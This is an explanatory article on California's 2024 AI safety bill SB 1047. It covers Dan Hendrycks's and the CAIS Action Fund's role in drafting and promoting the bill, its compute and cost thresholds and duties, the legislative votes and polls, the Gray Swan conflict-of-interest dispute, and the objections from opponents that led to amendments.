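# Dan Hendrycks, the CAIS Action Fund and California's SB 1047

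## The bill and how Hendrycks's organisation came to co-sponsor it

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed legal safety duties on companies training the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Three outside organisations officially co-sponsored the bill. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs.

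Hendrycks came to politics from machine learning. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and helped create MMLU, for some years a standard test of what language models know. CAIS does technical research on the risks of AI, and in May 2023 it organised a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. During the debate over SB 1047, Hendrycks was also safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on a salary of one dollar.

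### From an intent bill to three co-sponsors

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that backs the bill, lobbies for it and often helps to draft it. The legislator who introduces the bill, who would be called its sponsor in Congress, is its author. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, described the arrangement for SB 1047 on *Emergency Pod*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from the months when the bill could still be amended. He said that the sponsors gave technical advice and helped word amendments, while Wiener and his legislative director were closely involved throughout and would "make the final call".

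By most accounts, Wiener was interested in the subject before he had any sponsors. Calvin told the podcast 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that the senator had become interested through people in San Francisco, where AI risk is a common topic at parties. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cites a New York Times report that Wiener went to a series of "A.I. salons" in 2023. Alexander supported the bill and relied partly on anonymous sources among its supporters. He adds that a former girlfriend of his once explained AI risk to the senator.

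In September 2023 Wiener published SB 294, an intent bill, which outlines a legislator's plans and leaves the detailed provisions for later. He then looked for organisations that could help him write those provisions, and approached the three that became co-sponsors.

CAIS had only recently set up the Action Fund. Calvin said on The Cognitive Revolution that it did so partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept sending it inquiries. The Action Fund is a separate body because CAIS is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, which restricts lobbying, while a 501(c)(4) organisation such as the Action Fund may lobby freely. If Calvin has the order right, Wiener's office was asking CAIS for help before CAIS had a lobbying arm, though Calvin had an interest in presenting events in that order.

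Among the co-sponsors, the Action Fund contributed technical knowledge, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation founded by Sneha Revanur, contributed young campaigners. Late in the fight, Encode Justice also recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support the bill. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned with who gets the benefits of AI, came up with CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics, startups and community groups that cannot afford to rent one. When Senator Scott Wiener's office launched the bill with *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the group's director, Teri Olle, talked about a market controlled by a few corporations and about the public cloud, but did not mention catastrophe. Alexander supposes that someone struck a deal to merge two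 wish lists, which would explain how a bill about mass-casualty risks came to include a plan for cheap computing.

### Who wrote it

Critics made an issue of how much of the text came from Hendrycks's organisation. Dean Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, wrote that CAIS and Hendrycks had drafted the bill "in all but name", and called Hendrycks its "intellectual driving force". Ball was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, and had debated Calvin on The Cognitive Revolution. His article cites no draft, email or witness to the drafting. It relies on Calvin's own remark about why the Action Fund exists and on grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with the effective altruism movement, which had given CAIS nearly $10 million and had earlier funded pro-housing groups allied with Wiener. Ball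 also brought up Gray Swan, a startup that Hendrycks had co-founded and then said he would divest from. This evidence makes a close relationship plausible but doesn't show who wrote which clause.

Ball exaggerated, but his claim had some basis. An intent bill contains very little, and Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the three groups had put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's high-level aims. Alexander, who argued the other side, also credits the co-sponsors with much of the bill's detail, but says only that he imagines CAIS supplied technical expertise.

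In its announcement, Senator Scott Wiener's office traced the bill to President Biden's executive order on AI, AI companies' existing voluntary commitments, and the lessons of a decade of unchecked technology. It gave the co-sponsors only a single line and a quotation each. The Action Fund's quotation came from Calvin, and the announcement did not name Hendrycks.

The legislature's papers show that other people also changed the text. In April, a staff analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), noted that Wiener had agreed to remove a phrase left in by mistake during earlier amendments. In June, a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), set out the committee's own amendments, which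 included mandatory outside audits.

The record shows that the Action Fund was an official co-sponsor that supplied advice and wording. Wiener made the final decisions, and committees then rewrote parts of the result. It is reasonable to infer from Calvin's description that the Action Fund and its partners wrote most of the February version. Ball asserts that Hendrycks personally drafted provisions of the bill, but neither Calvin nor Alexander confirms this.

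### What the final bill required

The version that went to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), differed in many details from the one Wiener introduced. Under the final version, a company would first have had to work out whether the law applied to it.

For the period before 2027, the bill defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), where that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would reasonably assess the cost using average cloud prices on the day training began. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and at a cost above $10 million would become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would reset the operation thresholds each year, but it could not change the dollar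 thresholds, which would be adjusted only for inflation.

A rule of thumb puts the operations in a training run at about six for every parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a model) multiplied by every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Take a model of 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the size that Meta gave for the largest version of its Llama 3.1:

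6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the threshold, so the bill does not cover the model. Meta would have had to train a model with the same number of parameters on more than 41 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

A model trained with more than 10^26 operations could still fall outside the bill if it didn't meet the cost condition. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $139 million at $2 an hour and $69 million at $1 an hour. A model just over the compute threshold would be covered at the higher price but not at the lower one. As prices fell, a model would therefore have needed more computation to be covered. 80,000 Hours told listeners in its August 2024 summary of the bill that no existing model met the threshold.

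The duties all turned on "critical harm", which had four branches:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- the same level of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
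- other harms of comparable gravity.

The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training began, the developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol. It had to specify protections against critical harm, a testing procedure, and the conditions for shutting the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. The tests had to address what might happen after someone modified the model. Senior staff had to be responsible for carrying out the protocol. The developer had to review it every year and publish a copy, redacting it only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The state Attorney General could ask for the full version.

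Before training, the developer also needed cybersecurity protections and the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy or derivative of the model that the developer controlled. The definition excluded copies on other people's machines, which matters for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers buying enough computing to train a covered model and be able to cut them off.

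The bill generally held developers to a standard of reasonable care, a term from negligence law for the precautions a reasonable developer would take. Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. A court would consider the protocol's quality, how it compared with those of similar developers, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks, with no single factor being decisive. A separate clause banned release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

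The bill was less clear about who was responsible for a model after someone else had modified it. Listeners to the 80,000 Hours podcast heard a simple rule, that a fine-tuner who spent $10 million or more was responsible and that below that amount the original developer was. The definition that the California Legislature passed does not quite match this. It lists among the "derivatives" of a covered model copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* at a cost above $10 million. Read literally, this means that a cheaper fine-tune is not a derivative. A court might still have reached the simple rule, because the original developer had to test for the effects of modification and was responsible for harm that its own model "materially enabled".

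The bill required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026 and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Each developer also had to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had to report any safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. An event was a safety incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm and involved either the theft or escape of a model's parameters or a model acting on its own without a user's request.

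The bill's whistleblower protections were broader than its other provisions. Employees, contractors, unpaid safety advisers and corporate officers could report a breach to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. They could also report an unreasonable risk of critical harm from a model too small to be covered by the rest of the bill, even if their employer had broken no law. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

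The bill left enforcement mainly to the Attorney General, who could sue for damages and court orders. It capped civil penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that took $100 million of computing to train. They applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. This threshold was far lower than critical harm, so a company could have faced a penalty without any catastrophe.

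A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations. The bill kept a reduced version of CalCompute, in which a consortium would have designed the cluster and reported to the legislature, but only if a future budget funded the work.

### The votes

The bill went from introduction to final passage in just under seven months. The dates below come from the legislature's own documents and two bill-tracking pages, FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The May committee vote count comes from Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024).

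| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee hearing | |
| 16 May | A Senate committee approves it with amendments | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee hearing | |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the amended bill | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 or 29–9 |
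| 9 September | Bill goes to the governor | |

Published counts of the August votes differ. Astral Codex Ten gives the Assembly vote as 49–15, but the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), gives 48–16 in a version corrected on 19 September. One member changing from aye to no would account for the difference, and the Assembly lets members change their votes after a roll call, so the blog may have used an earlier tally. The enrolled bill gives the date of the Senate's last vote but no count. Astral Codex Ten reports 29–9, while other accounts report 30–9.

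The bill passed comfortably on either count, though with less agreement than in May. In the Assembly, seven Democrats voted against it and two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for it.

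## The case Hendrycks and the other sponsors made

After the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, Hendrycks called the vote "a landmark moment for AI safety" in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. He said that more powerful models required "workable solutions" to the risk of critical harm, and that California, home to most of the top AI labs, was about to make AI safer for everyone. He argued the case more fully in testimony to an Assembly committee on 2 July and in an essay for TIME in the last week of August.

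### Rules before a disaster

In *California’s Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People*, published in TIME, Hendrycks argued that an accident would hurt the AI industry more than a safety law would. His main example was Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Regulators overhauled their safety rules, plants became more expensive to run, and by his account nuclear power stopped expanding for 30 years while the country relied more on coal, oil and gas. He made the same argument about social media. In 2010, 67 per cent of its American adult users thought its effect was mostly positive, but by 2024, he wrote, 64 per cent of Americans viewed it negatively. He also told TechCrunch, in *California’s legislature just passed AI bill SB 1047* (2024), that "a major safety incident would likely be the biggest roadblock to further advancement".

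Three Mile Island supports only part of this argument. It suggests that one accident can set an industry back decades, although American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before 1979. It doesn't show that light rules adopted early prevent accidents. Nuclear plants already needed federal licences, which were much more burdensome than anything in SB 1047, and Hendrycks conceded that stricter regulation might not have averted the meltdown. An opponent could even use the example against the sponsors, since much of the added cost came from the regulation that followed.

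His other comparison was with aviation. He credited bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration with making flying the safest form of transport. Wiener also used aircraft as an example at the July hearing, which CalMatters transcribed in *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). He said that a pilot who crashes a plane into a building is responsible for it, but the manufacturer still has to follow safety procedures when designing the plane. These comparisons show that an industry can thrive under safety rules, but they are weaker as examples of regulating before people are harmed. Congress created the federal aviation agency in 1958, two years after an airliner collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people, and Wiener told the committee that a great many people had died on the roads before governments regulated cars in the 1960s.

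Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and company founder who testified against the bill, drew the opposite lesson from the history of cars. He said that nobody regulated cars in 1900 and that AI was at the same stage. The bill, he argued, addressed hypothetical risks with hypothetical tests. He wanted public money for research into good tests, and expected publicity and competition to make companies use them. If companies refused, he said, the state could then pass a law. Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked whether that meant waiting for a catastrophe. Hendrycks answered that it was "important to get ahead of these risks" and that nobody had done so with social media.

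Calvin, the Action Fund's policy counsel, gave a fuller answer in his 80,000 Hours interview, *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047*. He argued that the computing power used to train models was growing so fast, and legislation took so long, that a state waiting for clear proof of danger would act too late. He and Hendrycks both argued that acting early was also safe, because if the risks turned out to be imaginary, companies had nothing to fear from liability. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, objected that the bill would still cost something. Calvin agreed, but thought the cost was small compared with that of training a model, and likened it to fire insurance.

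Hendrycks had to defend that trade-off on 12 September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, in the Carnegie Endowment's hour-long online debate *The Future of AI Regulation* (2024). The motion was that the bill "in its current form" would do more good than harm if it became law, so the speakers had to compare it with no bill, not with an amended one. Stoica also spoke, as did Lauren Wagner, a researcher and investor who had criticised the bill in the press, so Hendrycks's partner was probably the fourth speaker, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan.

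That comparison depends on how much the bill would have lowered the odds of a disaster. If compliance cost all the covered developers together $50 million a year, the bill would break even by cutting the yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster by one percentage point, since 0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million. TechCrunch gives roughly $5 billion as a low estimate for the CrowdStrike computer outage of July 2024. Hendrycks's essay contains no estimate of how much the bill would have reduced the risk, so the calculation can't be completed.

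### From promises to duties

The sponsors also made a narrower argument that could persuade someone unsure about catastrophe. Large developers had already promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, but nobody could enforce those promises. The bill would let the state do so for the few companies able to spend over $100 million on training a model. The new duty would be modest because negligence law already required companies to take reasonable care.

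Hendrycks reminded the committee that the companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said that the bill was "simply codifying" what the industry itself regarded as good practice. But the bill added outside audits and penalties to the testing the companies had promised. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that executives who ask for regulation often want the government to impose their own current practices on everyone else and let them certify themselves. If so, their support for testing would not have extended to outside checks.

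To show that promises were unreliable, Hendrycks pointed to the departure of safety staff from OpenAI and said that Meta and Microsoft had disbanded their responsible-AI teams. Disbanding a team shows how easily management can remove the people who would carry out a commitment, though it doesn't prove that the company broke one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a report on LAist that he did not think the company "should be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately". OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to raise concerns. Hendrycks's underlying explanation was competition, which he called "the largest risk factor" in an earlier TIME profile, *Dan Hendrycks*. Longer testing lets rivals release first, so each company has a reason to cut corners even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. This is the best argument for a law over a pledge,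 because a law binds the rivals too.

It is less clear how much the bill would have enforced, because developers would have written their own protocols. Bengio (2024), the Montreal researcher whose work helped found modern AI, presented this as a virtue in Fortune, saying that the bill relied on companies' own assessments of risk and was "a bare minimum". Nathan Labenz, introducing The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, agreed with the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz that after its amendments it was mainly a transparency bill. A weak protocol would have given the state less to enforce, though the general duty of reasonable care would still have applied.

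Wiener told the committee that under existing negligence law, if someone used a model to burn down a building, the victims could sue the model's developer as well as the arsonist. He called that existing liability "profoundly broader" than anything in the bill. He also acknowledged that such suits would be contested and that the law was still developing, so he was comparing the bill with liability that courts had yet to define. On The Cognitive Revolution, Calvin argued more cautiously that reasonable care was already the general standard but a vague one, and that the bill would tell courts that for a frontier developer it included cybersecurity, testing and thinking about misuse. The state could also act on a breach without waiting for an injured person to sue.

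Hendrycks understated the bill's reach in one respect. He wrote in TIME that the Attorney General could act "only in extreme cases", but the final text allowed penalties for violations that caused an injury or property damage far short of critical harm. He also told readers that people "focused on distant future scenarios" had not drafted the bill. That needed some explanation, because he headed the organisation that published the 2023 statement on extinction. He would presumably say that he did not think the danger distant, since in the same essay he quotes Anthropic's warning that serious risks could arrive in "as little as 1-3 years".

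His co-sponsors emphasized other points. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action welcomed the Assembly vote as a way to hold "Big Tech accountable". Wiener told Semafor in June that he wanted a statute partly because a president can cancel an executive order (Quach, 2024, *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*). Hendrycks told the same reporter that AI safety was a bipartisan issue.

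### Who supported it

The most valuable endorsements came from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had led AI work at Google. Both knew the technology well enough to answer the charge that only people ignorant of it feared it. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth", while Bengio stressed how light the requirements were. Other prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun of Meta and Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng of Stanford, opposed the bill, so the endorsements did not reflect a consensus in the field for regulation.

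Elon Musk announced on 26 August that "all things considered" California should probably pass the bill, though he called it a tough decision. Hendrycks wrote in an essay that he had explained the bill to Musk days earlier and that Musk had asked to read the text before deciding. Musk's post doesn't mention this conversation, only his own 20 years of arguing for AI regulation. Hendrycks may well have prompted the endorsement, but the evidence for this is his own essay. The endorsement mattered partly because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, nobody could dismiss Musk as a Democrat hostile to progress. It also mattered because the law would probably have applied to Musk himself, whose company xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*).

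On 9 September, the day the bill reached the governor, at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter supporting it, according to Wikipedia's article on the bill. Those still working at OpenAI, Google or Meta were contradicting their employers, while Anthropic had by then given the bill qualified support. A 2024 Los Angeles Times editorial, *Why California should lead on AI regulation*, called the bill "an important first step".

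The actors' union SAG-AFTRA brought a different kind of political weight. According to Astral Codex Ten, its own letter to Newsom read as though the union mainly feared AI that copied performers' voices and took their jobs, which SB 1047 did not address. A later open letter from people in show business dealt more directly with catastrophic risk. Service workers' and consumer groups also spoke for the bill at the July hearing. Their support shows how broad the coalition was, but it is little evidence of whether the bill would have made AI safer.

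### The polls

Both sides claimed public support. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a group founded to press for AI regulation, asked about the bill in July for its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The question described a law requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions". It then gave both sides' arguments, including the worry that such laws hit small and open-source developers hardest. Democrats favoured the bill by 71 to 10 per cent and Republicans by 44 to 33. AIPI's announcement, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, also reported support of 64 to 17 per cent among voters who worked in technology. AIPI later tested Anthropic's proposed changes in *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, and found slightly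 higher support.

In August, the bill's opponents released a survey with a very different result. Rosenblatt (2024) reported the survey, conducted by his firm, Bold Decision, in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, a memo that names no client. Bold Decision told respondents that the bill would create a new agency to decide how companies could develop AI models. It also told them that small startups could face "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might take jobs and investment elsewhere. The question included no argument for the bill and didn't mention the $100 million threshold.

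After complaints about its earlier wording, AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, the Mercatus Center critic of the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the full text. The main question listed safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. It also presented opponents' fear of concentrated power and damage to open-source AI alongside supporters' fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

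| Poll in 2024 | People asked | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | California voters | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, on Anthropic's proposals | California voters | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |

The last two polls were a month apart and had similar online samples, with margins of error of about three percentage points, but net support went from minus 18 to plus 37. The wording must explain most of that 55-point gap, though opinion could have moved a little. The jointly written poll is the best of the four because an opponent helped write the questions. Even in that poll, support depended on the framing. When the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, 48 per cent sided with the supporters and 33 per cent with the critics.

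The polls also differed on whether states should act at all. Bold Decision's respondents preferred federal to state policy by 51 to 25 per cent. When AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, 47 per cent wanted the state to lead and 34 per cent wanted to leave it to the federal government.

Economic Security Project Action published the highest figures in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024): 80 per cent of registered voters nationally, and 77 per cent of Californians in an earlier poll by David Binder Research. Its California affiliate, Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill, so the jointly written poll is a safer guide. Calvin's claim that the "vast majority" of Californians were in favour considerably overstates 62 per cent support.

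### The Gray Swan dispute

In mid-July a startup called Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing and securing AI models, launched publicly with Hendrycks as a co-founder. Within days the news site Pirate Wires published *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024), which accused him of standing to profit from a market that his own bill would create. One copy of the article is dated 19 June, which must be wrong because the text mentions Hendrycks's testimony of 2 July. The correct date is probably 19 July.

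Hendrycks replied on X that the bill called for audits like those of the accounting firm PwC, which would check whether a company had done what it said, not whether its tests were good enough. He wrote that Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits and that he had no part in any work of that kind. Gorrell answered that an auditor would still need test data, which Gray Swan's product Shade could supply, and that developers might buy Gray Swan's tools to meet their own protocols. He also noted that Hendrycks called himself an adviser, while the company's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

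On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on SB 1047, would not design products to satisfy the bill's audit requirements, and would not become a compliance auditor. It said Hendrycks would give up his whole financial stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict. By the end of August he had told TechCrunch that he had divested "to send a clear signal", and he challenged the bill's "billionaire VC opposition" to do the same.

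Gorrell did show that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest. Hendrycks had a stake in Gray Swan, an AI safety company, while he campaigned for a law that would have made large developers spend more on AI safety. Legislators would have had good reason to want to know about that stake, but his opening testimony on 2 July covered his research and his post at CAIS and did not mention Gray Swan, which had not yet launched.

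Gorrell did not show that the stake influenced the bill. The Assembly privacy committee, not the Action Fund, added the mandatory audits in June. Gorrell also had to correct an early version of the article, which said that a proposed state agency would have the power to designate the auditors. But the bill already required model testing before the audits were added, and that could have brought Gray Swan customers even if it never audited anyone. Divestment ended Hendrycks's financial interest in that business, but it did not address Gorrell's other complaint, that a company Hendrycks advised might gain influence by setting the standards for safe AI.

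Some accounts say Hendrycks gave up $20 million. The figure comes from Astral Codex Ten, which first said that he had given away about that much in AI company equity after the conflict-of-interest accusations. A footnote then corrected this, saying that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount" and that the $20 million was equity in xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down. He kept to the same policy when he became an adviser to the data company Scale AI in November, telling Goldman that he held no equity there and would earn $12 a year (*Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, 2024).

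## The opponents' case and the amendments it produced

SB 1047's opponents were unusually mixed. Roll Call (2024) listed Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress among them. The loudest were two startup investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the accelerator Y Combinator. Some of their claims about the bill were false when made, but others identified real faults, and Wiener amended the text to address them, mainly in June and on 15 August.

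Calvin, of Hendrycks's organisation, listed the August amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* and gave the sponsors' reason for each. The table compares the final bill with earlier versions.

| Subject | Earlier text | Final text | Changed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 10^26 operations, or similar capability | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | June |
| Fine-tuning | No point at which the person modifying a model took over responsibility | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | June and August |
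| Shutdown duty | Unclear for models already released | Only models the developer controls | June and August |
| Lying to the state | Perjury | Civil liability | August |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board | August |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care | August |
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | August |

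### Startups and the falling price of computing

a16z's main fear was that a threshold fixed in 2024 would catch ordinary companies a few years later. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, made the case as a partner at the firm. Computing gets cheaper and algorithms get more efficient, he argued, so models that took far fewer than 10^26 operations would soon match the ones that legislators had in mind. He also warned that other states would copy California.

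Dean Ball and others thought the bill too broad, which was a fair criticism of its first version. Wiener wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (20 May 2024) that the bill covered models trained on 10^26 operations "or those with similar capabilities", so a small company that found a cheap way to match such a model might have come under the law. The June amendment added the $100 million floor. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) gives cheaper computing as the reason.

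Midha replied that the floor had the same flaw. He said nobody knew whether training costs included salaries, data or earlier failed runs. The final text settled most of this by counting only the cost of computing, at average cloud prices.

a16z (2024) kept up the argument after the change, writing to Wiener on 2 August that even early-stage startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million. Its evidence was that many startups, including several of its own, had raised more than that from investors, which is not the same as spending it on computing for one model. The firm also named three existing models, among them Llama 3.1, whose complete training runs exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and by Wiener's account no public model was covered.

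The firm was right that coverage would grow. It cited an estimate that the computing used to train models was increasing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer at Llama 3.1's level, about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would pass 10^26 in about eight months. Because of the cost floor, any newly covered developer would be spending over $100 million on a model, but a well-funded startup could spend that much. Wiener (2024) therefore overstated the case when he told a16z and Y Combinator on 1 July that startups "aren't covered".

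Midha also called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to shut out small ones. Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, which makes it hard to believe that they wanted it for that purpose. Two members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), made the argument more carefully, writing that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms could gain influence over the regulators.

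### Responsibility for other people's changes

Developers also worried about being held liable for what other people did with their models. Midha compared this to holding a carmaker liable for every crash in a car that its driver had modified. Fei-Fei Li made the same objection in Fortune on 6 August, writing that no developer could "predict every possible use" of a model (Li, 2024).

The bill never required that. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, a reply to her article, Marcus pointed out that the bill dealt only with critical harms and required reasonable safeguards against them. But the 16 May version did have a related fault. According to Brookings, it allowed one company to alter another's model indefinitely without ever becoming responsible for it.

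Wiener fixed this in two steps. By July the bill had a computing threshold above which a fine-tuner became a developer, and in August he added a $10 million spending floor that no agency could lower. In practice the computing threshold was harder to reach. On a rented chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours, which cost some $42 million at $2 an hour. A company could therefore have spent several times the $10 million floor without taking on a developer's duties.

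a16z's letter said that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. This was false. The bill did count modified copies as derivatives of the model, but it placed the duties on developers, and a small modification did not make anyone a developer.

The August amendments also made the original developer responsible only for harm that its model caused or "materially enabled". In an example Calvin gave, the developer would not be liable if a criminal turned its safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch.

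None of this satisfied a16z, because Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer". He regarded models as neutral tools, like databases, and thought the law should pursue the people who misuse them. Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, gave the best answer in a letter of 23 July. It wrote that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly don't hold the laptop's manufacturer liable, since the manufacturer could not have prevented the attack. An AI developer, however, can train a model to refuse to help. That is a good reason to treat AI developers and laptop manufacturers differently, but it is weaker for open-weight models, because people who download the weights can train the refusals away.

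### The shutdown duty and open-weight models

Li's most influential objection concerned the shutdown duty, which critics called the "kill switch". She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody else might delete, and that the open-source community would suffer badly. She added that universities depended on open models for research and for teaching students how such systems work. The next day, Representative Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, took up the point in writing to Wiener, arguing that no entrepreneur would build a product around a system if its developer "could pull the plug at any time".

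Wiener had been saying since May that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. In his reply to Lofgren on 11 August, Wiener (2024) called the bill "clear" on this, but its wording was not entirely clear. An amendment of 20 June had limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", and the bill counted unmodified copies as derivatives. But the same definition also listed "a covered model" without that limit, as a16z had pointed out in its letter. Brookings found it ambiguous whether Li had misrepresented the bill, because the wording could have caused confusion. The August amendments met the objection by adding the missing words.

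Lofgren's point about entrepreneurs applied less to open models than to models that companies rent out over the internet. The owners of those models can already switch them off, so her worry there was about the state forcing a shutdown. In August, Wiener removed the bill's explicit mention of shutdown and deletion as remedies, though a court could still have issued an injunction. The final text also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

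Li also argued that academic models fell below the threshold only because universities had so little computing, and that better public funding would bring them under the law. For that to happen, a university would have had to spend over $100 million on computing for one model. Public universities might have been exempt altogether, because the final definition of a "person" referred to nongovernmental organisations. In August Wiener moved the proposed CalCompute cluster to the University of California, partly to help academics.

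Li had a business interest in AI policy that her article did not mention. Lovely reported in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that Li had founded a billion-dollar startup with backing from a16z. Lovely strongly supported the bill, but Fortune (2024) also covered the company, World Labs, and said it had raised $230 million. Readers should have known about this interest, particularly as Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress relied on Li's article. It doesn't show that her argument was wrong, because the shutdown clause was ambiguous regardless of who had invested in her company.

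The fix to that clause left a more serious problem for open-weight models, because developers would still have owed reasonable care when they released a covered model. A developer can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards or withdraw a model while it stays on the company's own servers, but not after publishing the weights. Brookings notes that determined users could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. So if tests showed that a model had dangerous abilities, a jury might have found it careless to publish the weights, whatever safeguards the developer had added.

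Much of the open-source opposition came from this fear. Yann LeCun of Meta suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI, and many developers expected liability to stop Meta from publishing its Llama models. Lofgren said small companies had access to advanced models only because bigger companies gave them away. She also cited a July report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which had advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being.

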